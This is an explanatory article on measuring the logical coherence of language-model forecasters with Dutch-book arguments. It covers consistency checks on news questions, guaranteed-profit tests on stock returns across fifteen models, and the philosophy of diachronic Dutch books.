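Some checks are easier to pass than others. The consequence, "and" and "or" checks only require a forecast to lie within a range, while the other seven require forecasts to satisfy an equation exactly. A system that answered 0.5 to every question would pass seven of the ten checks. It would fail the "but" check, which requires one forecast to equal the sum of two others, and the two conditional checks, which require one forecast to equal the product of others.

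### How the questions were made

Paleka and his co-authors needed questions whose answers they could look up but the models could not have learned in training. They collected more than 500 questions that closed between May and August 2024 on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. They kept the 242 that passed a check by OpenAI's GPT-4o for clear wording and precise criteria.

They also had language models write questions from about 1,000 news articles published in July and August 2024. News stories mostly report things that happened, so the answer to most of these questions would have been "yes". To balance them, GPT-4o changed one or two details in each, for example by turning a question about a software upgrade for Tesla cars in China into one about Ford cars elsewhere. A model with access to the web then looked up the answers. The researchers dropped questions for which it found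 no answer or gave one that contradicted the original article. This left 2,621 questions, of which they used 1,000. They estimated that fewer than 5% of the answers were wrong.

GPT-4o also wrote the related questions. It rated how well 2,000 possible combinations of questions went together, to avoid absurd ones such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given Sri Lanka's rice harvest in 2040. The researchers used the 200 highest-rated combinations for each check. Another model call rejected groups without the intended logical relation. One example in its instructions pairs "at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" with "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050". The first implies the second only if the world has at least 6 billion people by then.

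Such mistakes matter because the test would count them against a perfectly coherent forecaster. The more recent *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gives some idea of how reliable machine-written groups can be. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the related questions, another model call filtered them, and the researchers read 150 of the approved groups and found none that were wrong. However, that study used a better model and simpler relations than the conditional ones here.

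### How often the models contradict themselves

The models were versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Most of them answered both directly and after writing out their reasoning, and counting these separately made 15 forecasters. None could search the web, and they answered each question without seeing the related ones. For each check, nearly all of them answered 500 groups of questions, 200 from the platforms and 300 from the news, but o1-preview answered only 50 because of its cost.

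OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason at length, and Paleka and his co-authors describe it as one of the best reasoning models of the time, but it failed more than half of the negation and paraphrase checks. Its average score on the arbitrage metric was 0.06, well above the threshold for a failure. The chat model GPT-4o mini averaged 0.030 on the news questions in another of the paper's experiments, so training in reasoning had not made o1-mini more coherent than this cheaper model.

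The table gives o1-mini's failure rates on the arbitrage metric and the correlation, across forecasters, between each check's average score and the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that forecasters' Brier scores rise in an exact straight line with their contradictions, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. In each cell, the first number is for the platform questions and the second is for the news questions.

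| Check | o1-mini's failure rate | Correlation with Brier score, arbitrage metric | Correlation with Brier score, frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 | 0.67, −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 | 0.61, 0.24 |
| Consequence | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 | 0.52, 0.30 |
| And | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 | 0.72, 0.71 |
| Or | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 | 0.24, −0.31 |
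| And-or | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 | 0.25, 0.06 |
| But | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 | 0.67, 0.77 |
| Conditional | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 | 0.87, 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 | 0.77, 0.06 |
| All ten together | – | 0.62, 0.49 | 0.85, 0.66 |

Contradictions on the conditional checks correlated most strongly with the Brier score, at 0.92 on the platform questions and around 0.7 on the news questions. Negation, the simplest check and the usual textbook example of a Dutch book, had a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with worse negation scores tended to be slightly more accurate. A system that answered 0.5 to every question would fail only the three checks with the highest arbitrage correlations on the news questions.

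These correlations are based on at most 14 forecasters. Paleka and his co-authors left out any with a Brier score worse than that of always answering 0.5, such as the smallest Llama model when it answered directly. This was cautious, because including forecasters that were both inaccurate and inconsistent would have strengthened the correlation they hoped to find. If the 14 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.98 for the conditional result (0.92) and from about −0.75 to 0.21 for negation (−0.36). So the conditional result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the negative correlation for negation could easily be. The true uncertainty is larger, because several of the forecasters are the same model with a different prompt.

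Part of the correlation may only show that better models are better in general. For comparison, Paleka and his co-authors used the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. These error rates correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined arbitrage metric's correlations were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, and with so few forecasters the difference is too small to mean much. The frequentist metric beat MMLU by more, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66, and so did the conditional check by itself.

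Even the Brier scores are an imperfect measure of ability. A model with more recent training data has more information about the summer of 2024, so it can beat a more capable model whose data stops earlier.

### Using the bettor to correct the forecasts

The bettor makes a sure profit by moving the system's prices to coherent ones. Paleka and his co-authors built a system called ArbitrageForecaster to test whether these coherent prices are better forecasts than the originals. It handles each question as follows.

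1. It writes the related questions for one of the checks, such as the negation.
2. It asks an ordinary model for a forecast on each question separately.
3. It calculates the prices at which the most profitable trades would leave the market, and returns the one for the original question.

If the model gives a statement 0.5 and its negation 0.6, for example, ArbitrageForecaster answers 0.45.

This does not guarantee consistent answers, because the system corrects each question separately. Suppose it corrects for paraphrases, and the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a reworded version, and 0.7 to a rewording of that version. For the original question, the system combines 0.5 and 0.6 and returns about 0.55. For the reworded version, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and returns about 0.65. The two answers are still 0.10 apart after the correction.

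One remedy is to apply the correction several times, each time to the forecasts from the previous round. For paraphrases, each round averages over a longer chain of rewordings, so neighboring questions end up with nearly the same average. The method suits negation especially well, because negating a question twice roughly restores the original.

Repeating the correction is expensive. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question in the first round, and each further round would multiply that number by 49. Paleka and his co-authors estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini, so they tried only three of the checks. The results below are for GPT-4o mini on the news questions after four rounds. For expected evidence, each round added a new related question.

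| Check used for the correction | Average arbitrage metric on that check, before and after | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036, 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013, 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036, 0.003 and 0.013, 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015, 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

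The correction always improved results on the check it used. When it used the negation check, the failure rate on that check fell from 43% to 9%. But contradictions on other checks grew. The average score on the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the score on the "and" check rose from 0.006 to 0.035. The forecasts also became less accurate. Paleka and his co-authors conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or results on checks it does not use.

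Expected evidence looks like an exception because it improved the average score on all ten checks and lowered the Brier score by 6%, but these gains may have little to do with arbitrage. The method combines several forecasts that bear on the same question, and averaging helps by itself. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaging ten answers from GPT-5.1 to each question, without using the logical relations between questions, lowered the Brier score by 7% and the squared error on negations by 76%.

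The same study suggests why correcting forecasts with negations might make them worse. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their negations, although the events were the same. Combining a good answer with a worse one can easily produce a less accurate forecast than the good answer alone. The arbitrage calculation treats both answers alike because the prices don't show which one came from more careful reasoning.

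A model can reconcile forecasts more accurately if it also sees the reasoning behind them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set lowered the Brier score by 2.8%. The researchers then trained a small model on past outcomes to reconcile related forecasts using GPT-5.1's explanation for each one. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the check. Without the explanations, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%, though most of the inconsistency still disappeared. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore depended on the evidence in the explanations, which a bettor who sees only prices can't use.

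### Three thousand checks on events before 2028

Paleka and his co-authors released a set of 3,000 checks, 300 of each kind, on events whose outcomes nobody knew yet. They built it from 900 machine-written questions that resolve by 2028, such as whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years running and whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union.

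The paper reports results for only one forecaster, GPT-4o with written reasoning. GPT-4o failed 7% of the consequence checks, 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks, and averaged 0.029 on the arbitrage metric. The paper also gives each score divided by the number of questions in the check. GPT-4o did worse on the double conditional than on negation by total profit (0.044 against 0.033) but better per question (0.011 against 0.016), because the double conditional involves four questions and negation only two. The metric puts all contradictions in one unit, but the ranking of the checks by severity depends on whether one counts profit per group of questions or per question.

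Unlike an ordinary test, this one has no answers that could leak into a model's training data and make the test worthless. Developers could still train a model to pass the checks, and Paleka and his co-authors suggest keeping part of any future version secret. Scores from different years are also hard to compare. The training data of a 2026 model may include news of a year of slow growth that rules out the Australian question, which would let the model answer close to 0 on everything related to it. If it scored better than GPT-4o did in 2024, the reason might be more recent news rather than greater coherence.

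Few results have been published for newer models on these checks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the 2028 questions before and after training it on the outcomes of news events. Its average arbitrage metric improved from 0.031 to 0.026, a fall of 15% according to the paper's detailed table, though the main text gives 44%. The score on the "and" check fell by 75%, while the score on negation rose by 46%. Even before this training, the model was about as consistent as GPT-4o, which again suggests that the metric is a poor guide to general ability.

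Meanwhile, language models have become much better forecasters. ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Paleka and his co-authors also tested, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.117 (lower is better). A year later, Grok 4.20 from xAI scored 0.102, still 0.017 behind the superforecasters.

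By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for current news. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that runs a team of superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* to measuring constantly improving systems against a "frozen human baseline". The institute acknowledges this limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

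Betting markets are still hard for language models to beat. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) had four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, search the web and forecast all 104 matches. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of the matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

Greater accuracy has not removed the contradictions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster, which searched the web before each answer, on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The paper compared its forecasts for events and their negations, but did not use the ten checks or the arbitrage metric. The squared difference between each pair's sum and 1 averaged 0.047, the same as if every pair had missed by about 0.22. Forecasts of 0.61 and 0.61 would miss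 by that much, which is slightly more than the Mars prices did.

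## The largest guaranteed profit against fifteen models on stock returns

The ten checks for news forecasts each cover one rule of probability, so a model can pass several of them and still give contradictory probabilities. Suppose a system prices bets on the next day's return on a stock, which can fall in one of four ranges. It gives 0.2 to each single range, 0.5 to each combination of two, and 0.8 to each combination of three. These prices pass every negation check, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. They also pass every consequence check, because a combination always costs more than any smaller one it contains. But a bettor can buy a ticket on each of the four ranges for 0.80 in total, and exactly one ticket will pay 1. The bettor makes a sure 0.20, or 0.05 per unit of stake. An "or" check would have found this contradiction, but a tester who picks checks by hand has to think of including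 it.

Andrews proposes building tests on "if and only if" theorems such as de Finetti's, so that one test covers every possible check of the same answers and the tester doesn't have to choose among checks. The first version of the proposal, from February 2026, used the guaranteed profit only as a penalty in training. The August version also used it in evaluation.

Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for the whole list of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. But if the model gives two probabilities for one event because the tester described it in two ways, that counts as a contradiction.

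### Choices as well as probabilities

Andrews extends the idea from stated probabilities to choices, using a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model has 10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost 1 and bread costs 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When apples cost 2 and bread costs 1, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 8 and kept 2. So it preferred the first basket on one occasion and the second on the other, which nobody with stable preferences would do if they valued the leftover money.

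Afriat's theorem states that a list of purchases contains no cycle of this kind if and only if some utility function, a numerical ranking of baskets, explains all the purchases. One measure of how bad a cycle is is how far the budgets have to shrink before it disappears. Here they have to shrink to 8, or 0.8 of their original size, so the penalty is 0.2. This measure misses some cycles in which a rejected basket would have cost exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that such ties have probability 0 if the tester draws the prices at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget.

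A further theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, deals with beliefs and preferences together. The model repeatedly divides a budget among tickets that each pay out in a different outcome, with prices changing each time. The theorem gives a condition that the model's purchases meet if and only if one probability distribution and one utility function for money, with diminishing returns, explain them all. Andrews knew of no study that had applied this test to language models, though there had been experiments on their choices between baskets of goods. In one from 2023, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on average, better than human subjects, but the experiment used only two goods and few budgets, so cycles had little chance to appear.

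### A hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar applied the part about probabilities in September 2026. They chose stock returns because the logical relations between ranges of returns are known exactly and people already trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if a price ends in a given range.

They randomly picked 50 trading days between August 15 and December 23, 2025, and two stocks for each day. This gave 100 stock-days covering 98 different stocks. The period begins just after August 5, when OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, so its training data is unlikely to include these returns.

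For each stock-day, the model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns with their dates, but not the company's name. The returns were in units of their own standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary. The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or at least 1. These ranges can be combined in 16 ways. Excluding the combinations with none or all of the ranges leaves 14 events to ask about.

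Andrews and Sarkar asked each of the 14 questions in a separate session, where the model could not see the other questions or its answers to them. They wanted to imitate ordinary use, in which different people ask related questions in unconnected chats. The model had to reply with a single number to four decimal places. A linear program then found the book with the largest guaranteed profit against all 14 answers.

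The fifteen models came from seven developers. OpenAI's were GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, and the Luna, Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's were Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. The others were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B answered each question five times, and Andrews and Sarkar averaged the profits from the five rounds. To save money, they ran each of the other models only once. Of the study's 365,100 queries, 345,500 went to GPT-OSS-120B.

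### Twenty-four and twenty-three make forty-nine

Andrews and Sarkar took their worked example, used above to explain the linear program, from a particularly incoherent set of answers. The bettor buys tickets on two narrow ranges (−1 to 0 and 0 to 1) and sells one on the wide range (−1 to 1). The table gives the bettor's result for one ticket of each kind.

| Next day's return | Bought at 0.4000 | Bought at 0.3833 | Sold at 0.8167 | Total |
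|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |
| −1 to 0 | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| At least 1 | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

Per unit of total stake, this is the guaranteed profit of about 0.011 given earlier.

The contradiction may have come from a counting error. The model was given 60 past returns, and its prices equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so it seems to have counted the past returns in each range and given their share as its forecast. If so, it counted 24 returns in one half of the wide range and 23 in the other, but 49 instead of 47 in the whole range, and the bettor's profit comes from that miscount.

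Counting past returns is a sensible way to forecast a stock's next return, and it is coherent when done correctly because shares of the same 60 returns always add up. One example can't show how often the models worked this way. Where they did, the guaranteed profit would mostly have measured how reliably they counted. In a book like this, a miscount of one gives a guaranteed profit of 1/180, or about 0.006.

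### From 0.002 to 0.2

GPT-OSS-120B had an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005 of the profit, so the contradictions are real. They are also small, since an average of 0.0021 means that on a typical day no price has to move by more than about a fifth of a percentage point to make the set coherent.

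This was the best result of the fifteen. Mistral Small 3.2 had the worst, at 0.1994, about twice the guaranteed profit in the Mars example. A system that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would score 0.25, because the four single-range tickets would cost 2 and pay 1. Mistral Small 3.2's score was closer to that than to the 0 a coherent system would get.

Guaranteed profits differed across the models by a factor of almost 100, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. For profit, the interval for the difference between two models excluded zero in 101 of the 105 pairs. For the Brier score, it did so in 32. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

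The two ranges are not directly comparable, even though they make coherence look more variable than accuracy. A guaranteed profit can fall to 0, but nobody can predict tomorrow's stock returns well enough to get a Brier score close to 0. If returns followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation as before, a forecaster who used that curve for every stock would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, which is near the middle of the models' range.

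The Brier score also averages over all 14 answers, while the guaranteed profit depends on the worst contradiction. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probabilities but prices the two narrow ranges 0.20 too low and the wide one 0.20 too high. The bettor is guaranteed a profit of 0.20 per unit of stake, about as much as against Mistral Small 3.2. But the three errors raise the expected Brier score by only 0.12 / 14, or about 0.009, because each adds 0.04 to the expected squared error of one answer.

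Some of the other models were trained on data from after the test period, which might have included the stocks' returns. Andrews and Sarkar note that this could affect those models' Brier scores. It would not invalidate the profit measure, though a model that had memorized every return would score 0 on both.

The order of the models might also depend on how the questions were asked. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for close study because it seemed especially coherent in early trials on other data, and they tried nearly all their variations on it alone. Some of these variations changed its score about tenfold, as described below. A change of that size would not close the gap between the best and worst models, but it could easily reorder models with similar scores.

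### Two stocks, several days

The 14 questions about one stock test only simple addition. To test more complex logic, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the histories of both stocks from the same day. They asked the 14 questions about each stock, and also about the 16 ways the two returns could combine.

Suppose the model gives stock A a 0.34 chance of a return between 0 and 1. It also gives a 0.10 chance to each of the four events in which A's return is in that range and stock B's return is in one of its own four ranges. These four prices should add up to 0.34, but they add up to 0.40. The bettor sells the four joint tickets and buys the single one, for a guaranteed profit of 0.06 on a stake of 5. Checking each stock's own 14 prices separately would not reveal the problem.

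Without the joint questions, putting both stocks on one list gives the bettor only the larger of the two separate profits. Any coherent prices for A are compatible with any coherent prices for B, so the two sets can be corrected independently, and the larger correction is the score. Adding the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, with an interval from 0.0020 to 0.0030. This increase is larger than the whole profit in the original test. The model was also less coherent about a single stock when the second stock's history was in the prompt.

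Another version asked about up to four days in a row. For four days, the list had 248 questions, including questions on each day separately, on pairs of days, and on whole patterns of rises and falls. Here too, questions that connected the days raised the profit. Results for different numbers of days are harder to compare, because the introduction to each question mentioned the whole period. The model's answers about the first day were significantly more coherent when the introduction mentioned three days than when it mentioned two, although the event was the same.

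A longer list can raise the score by its length alone, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length. Each list had the four ranges for stock A and four joint events.

| | Linked list | Dispersed list |
|---|---|---|
| Joint events (example) | A falls below −1, with each of B's four ranges | Each of A's four ranges, with one of B's ranges |
| What logic requires of them | The four prices add up to the price of "A falls below −1" | No joint price exceeds the price of its range for A |

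The average profit was 0.00097 higher with the linked lists (interval 0.00081 to 0.0012). In a similar comparison across two days, the difference was 0.0021 (0.0019 to 0.0023).

These differences show that a score depends on how the statements are connected as well as how many there are, which is another reason to compare models only on the same list. The linked list contains an additional equation, and an equation is much easier to violate than an upper limit. The differences don't show that the model reasons worse about linked events, because it answered each question in a separate session, without any indication of which kind of list the question belonged to.

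### Headlines, instructions and a phone battery

Andrews and Sarkar then kept the same 14 events but changed the elicitation, which is how they got a probability from the model. They added the following kinds of information to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt, one version at a time.

| Addition to the prompt | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| How many of the 60 past returns fell in each range | Significantly lower |
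| Instructions to count these returns, start from the shares and then use judgment | Much higher |
| The company's name | Somewhat higher |
| The name and a news headline about the company | Much higher |

The first two results look odd together because both prompts point the model to the same frequencies. The miscount in the worked example suggests an explanation. All 14 sessions start from the same correct numbers when the prompt gives the counts, but with the instructions each session has to count for itself and then adjust the result by judgment, so the adjustments can differ across sessions. A headline may have a similar effect, because it gives each session a reason to depart from the frequencies but doesn't specify how far. Andrews and Sarkar did not test these explanations.

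Extra information can improve a forecast while making the answers less coherent. For example, a headline about a takeover bid is a good reason to expect a large move. A perfectly coherent forecaster would account for it in all 14 answers, but a model that handles each question separately may apply it fully to some and hardly at all to others.

In the last set of additions, the person asking mentioned having had coffee, having a tenth of their savings in the company, being scared about the stock, loving to gamble, feeling optimistic, or having a phone battery at 70%. In one version, the person claimed to know nothing about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Andrews and Sarkar report significant increases in profit for all of these except the remark about gambling. The gut feeling and the optimism had the largest effects, and irrelevant details could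 raise the profit by an order of magnitude.

A small pull toward a number is enough to do this. Suppose a model starts with coherent prices and then moves each of them a tenth of the way toward 0.70. The four single-range prices, which added up to 1, now add up to 0.9 × 1 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. A bettor who sells all four tickets is guaranteed a profit of 0.18 / 4 = 0.045 per unit of stake, more than twenty times GPT-OSS-120B's score without any remarks.

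The remark about a gut feeling is less clearly irrelevant than the one about the phone battery. The same sentence accompanied the question whether the return would fall below −1 and the question whether it would not, so in effect the person gave 70% to both. A forecaster who treated this as weak evidence would raise both answers, and a bettor could exploit the result, but the contradiction would have come from the person asking. A contradiction after the phone battery remark can't be blamed on the person, because the battery has no bearing on any of the questions. The same is true of optimism about the stock, because even if the model took it as evidence that the price would rise, the evidence was the same in all 14 sessions.

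### All fourteen questions at once

Most of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence disappeared when it answered all 14 questions in a single reply. The remaining profit was about what rounding would produce.

The profit fell significantly when Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event together with its negation, but it rose when they asked together about events that merely overlapped or excluded each other. So the model seems to benefit from seeing questions whose answers tightly restrict each other, and from little else about the format.

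The task is also easy when the model can see all the questions. A model that chooses four probabilities adding up to 1 can get the other ten by addition. Most questions about wars or elections don't reduce to four numbers, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that their results come from one kind of forecast. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests a broader range of questions, including politics, economics, technology and social events, and also compares separate chats with a single one. It treats coherence within one chat as the weaker requirement. A model might produce a coherent set of 14 prices in one chat and a different coherent set in the next, and a bettor who could trade in both chats would profit from the difference.

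Asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers helped much less. The guaranteed profit against the averaged prices can't exceed the average profit of the separate rounds, and it can be lower. For example, if a model prices a statement and its negation at 0.5 and 0.6 in one round and at 0.5 and 0.4 in another, both pairs are incoherent, but their averages, 0.5 and 0.5, are coherent. Averaging helps only if the errors vary between rounds. GPT-OSS-120B gave exactly the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, so its contradictions were mostly stable and averaging could remove little of them.

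### Returns in 2027, 2030 and 2035

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) argues that researchers next need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines from traditional questions to other kinds. Andrews and Sarkar tried questions that nobody can grade yet, by moving the target day 2, 5 or 10 years into the future. They still gave the model the 60 returns from 2025, but now asked it to forecast the stock's one-day return on the first trading day after the anniversary, not its return over the whole period. They also told it to assume that the stock would still be listed.

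| Target day | Average guaranteed profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| 2 years later | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
| 5 years later | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| 10 years later | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

The profit on the long-range questions was between three and four times as high as for the next day, but it did not rise between 2 and 10 years. If distance in time made the model less coherent, the profit should probably have risen over those eight years. The wording may be responsible instead, since the long-range prompts were longer and included the condition about the stock's survival. Much smaller changes of wording affected the score in the other experiments. Putting the same long prompt before a question about the next day would help separate the two explanations.

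## Bets placed before and after a model updates

In the tests of news forecasts and stock returns, the bettor trades against prices that are all based on the same information. A bettor who can trade again after the system learns something can also profit from the way its prices change, even if they are coherent at every moment. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book. David Lewis constructed the standard one, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

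### Lewis's bets

Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.5 to a crewed landing on Mars by 2040. It gives 0.4 to the combined statement that a landing happens by then and people live on Mars in 2070. These probabilities imply a conditional probability of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for people living on Mars in 2070, given a landing by 2040. But if the landing happens, the system will give a probability of only 0.6 to people living on Mars in 2070, and the bettor knows this.

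Following the recipe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bettor sells the system three contracts today:

1. a ticket that pays 1 if the combined statement is true, for 0.40;
2. a contract that pays 0.80 if there is no landing, for 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40;
3. a contract that pays 0.20 if there is a landing, for 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10.

If the landing happens, the bettor also buys a ticket on "people live on Mars in 2070" from the system at the new price of 0.60.

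| The system's money | No landing by 2040 | Landing by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the three contracts | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Payout on the second or third contract | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| Sale of the last ticket | – | +0.60 |
| Payouts in 2070 | – | 0, because the two tickets cancel |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The system considers each price fair at the time of the trade, yet it loses 0.10 either way. The loss is the gap between 0.8 and 0.6, multiplied by the probability of a landing. If the system's new price were above 0.8, the bettor would reverse all the trades. The system avoids the loss only by moving to exactly 0.8, its earlier conditional probability. This way of updating is called conditionalization. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that conditionalization protects a system from such books.

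The argument assumes, among other things, that the bettor knows in advance how the system will react to the news, as Bas van Fraassen pointed out. If someone changes their mind in 2040 without having planned to, the bettor wouldn't know today whether to buy or sell. This is less of an obstacle with a language model, because a tester can put the possible news in a prompt and see what price the model gives.

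The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has stressed that the possible pieces of news must also not overlap. Suppose someone rolls a die and then truthfully tells the system either "it is at least 3" or "it is at most 4". A system that conditionalizes on the words of the message prices a ticket that pays 1 if the roll is 3 or 4 at 1/3 before the message and at 1/2 after either message. The bettor buys the ticket from the system for 1/3 and sells it back for 1/2, for a guaranteed profit of 1/6.

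The system can avoid this by treating the message itself as the evidence. If the speaker tosses a coin to choose between the messages when both are true, the right price stays at 1/3. Language models get much of their evidence from people who chose what to mention, so they could easily make the same mistake.

### Today's price and the average of tomorrow's

A system that conditionalizes can't expect its own price to rise or to fall. Suppose it would move to 0.8 after a landing and to 0.1 if 2040 passed without one. It gives each case a probability of 0.5, so it expects a later price of 0.45 on average, and today's price must be 0.45 too. In symbols,

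$$p_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{later}}\,],$$

where the average uses the system's own probabilities for what it will learn. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale, and the condition is known as the martingale property. It allows large changes of mind, as long as the system couldn't have predicted their direction. The "expected evidence" check on news forecasts had the same form, but it used conditional forecasts given beforehand, whereas the martingale property concerns the prices the system really gives after the news.

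The property is weaker than conditionalization. Suppose the system reacted to the news backwards, moving to 0.1 after a landing and to 0.8 without one. The average would still be 0.45. Lewis's bets would take 0.35 from this system because they include a ticket on the combined statement, and the price of that ticket shows that the system used to consider settlement more likely if there was a landing. A bettor who could trade only tickets on the landing and on people living on Mars would have no guaranteed profit.

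Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, consider a bettor who offers bets on the final question after each piece of news but can't bet on combinations of the news and the answer. They prove that an agent is safe from sure losses against this bettor if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule, even if it is wrong about how likely the news was under each answer. A bettor who knows the right likelihoods can still set up bets on which such an agent loses on average. A model can therefore satisfy the martingale property and still misjudge what its evidence shows.

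### Disagreeing with one's later self

Van Fraassen turned the same idea into a principle he called Reflection. Your probability for a statement today, supposing that you will later give it probability $r$, should be $r$. If you violate Reflection, a bettor who knows your later probabilities can make a diachronic Dutch book against you.

David Christensen's counterexample is a person who has just taken a drug that, in an hour, will make them believe they can fly. Reflection requires them to be confident that they can fly, on the supposition that they will come to believe it, but they obviously shouldn't be. A bettor could buy a ticket on "I can fly" from them now for 0.01 and sell it back in an hour for 0.99, but the fault would lie with the drug.

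Forgetting can cause a similar loss. In William Talbott's example, someone who had spaghetti last night is 99% sure of it. A year from now, they will have forgotten and will say 10%, because they eat spaghetti about one day in ten. The bettor sells them a ticket on the spaghetti for 0.99 now and buys it back for 0.10 in a year. The person would be foolish to avoid this loss by doubting today what they had for dinner last night.

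Christensen concludes that a Dutch book whose bets are spread over time doesn't reveal the kind of inconsistency that makes a person irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this reasoning would also excuse people who plan to violate conditionalization. Others have therefore tried to distinguish Lewis's Dutch book, which targets those people, from the one against people who violate Reflection.

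- Christopher Hitchcock looks at what the bettor has to know. In the spaghetti case, the bettor may need information that the forgetful person no longer has, which would make the loss unremarkable. But the drug leaves memory intact, so this doesn't help with Christensen's example.
- R. A. Briggs observes that the bets against someone who violates Reflection lose only in worlds where that person has the credences in question. Bets against someone who violates conditionalization lose in every world. On this view, violating Reflection shows self-doubt, which need not be incoherent. Anna Mahtani replies that Briggs's test still counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherence.
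- Simon Huttegger accepts Reflection as an ideal of consistency, but says that departing from it can be the most reasonable choice in bad circumstances.

Huttegger's answer seems the most useful for testing AI systems. The bettor's profit shows that the earlier and later prices disagree, but a tester has to find out separately whether the system learned something, forgot something or was misled. A model that treats the price it would give after reading a page of propaganda as unreliable has good reason to violate Reflection.

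### Nine percent of the system's wealth

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a bettor can take this way. It compares a system's current prediction with its expected future prediction, which is the average of the predictions it would give after updating, weighted by the probability it assigns to each update. The total variation distance $D$ between the two is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. For a yes-or-no statement, $D$ is the difference between the two prices.

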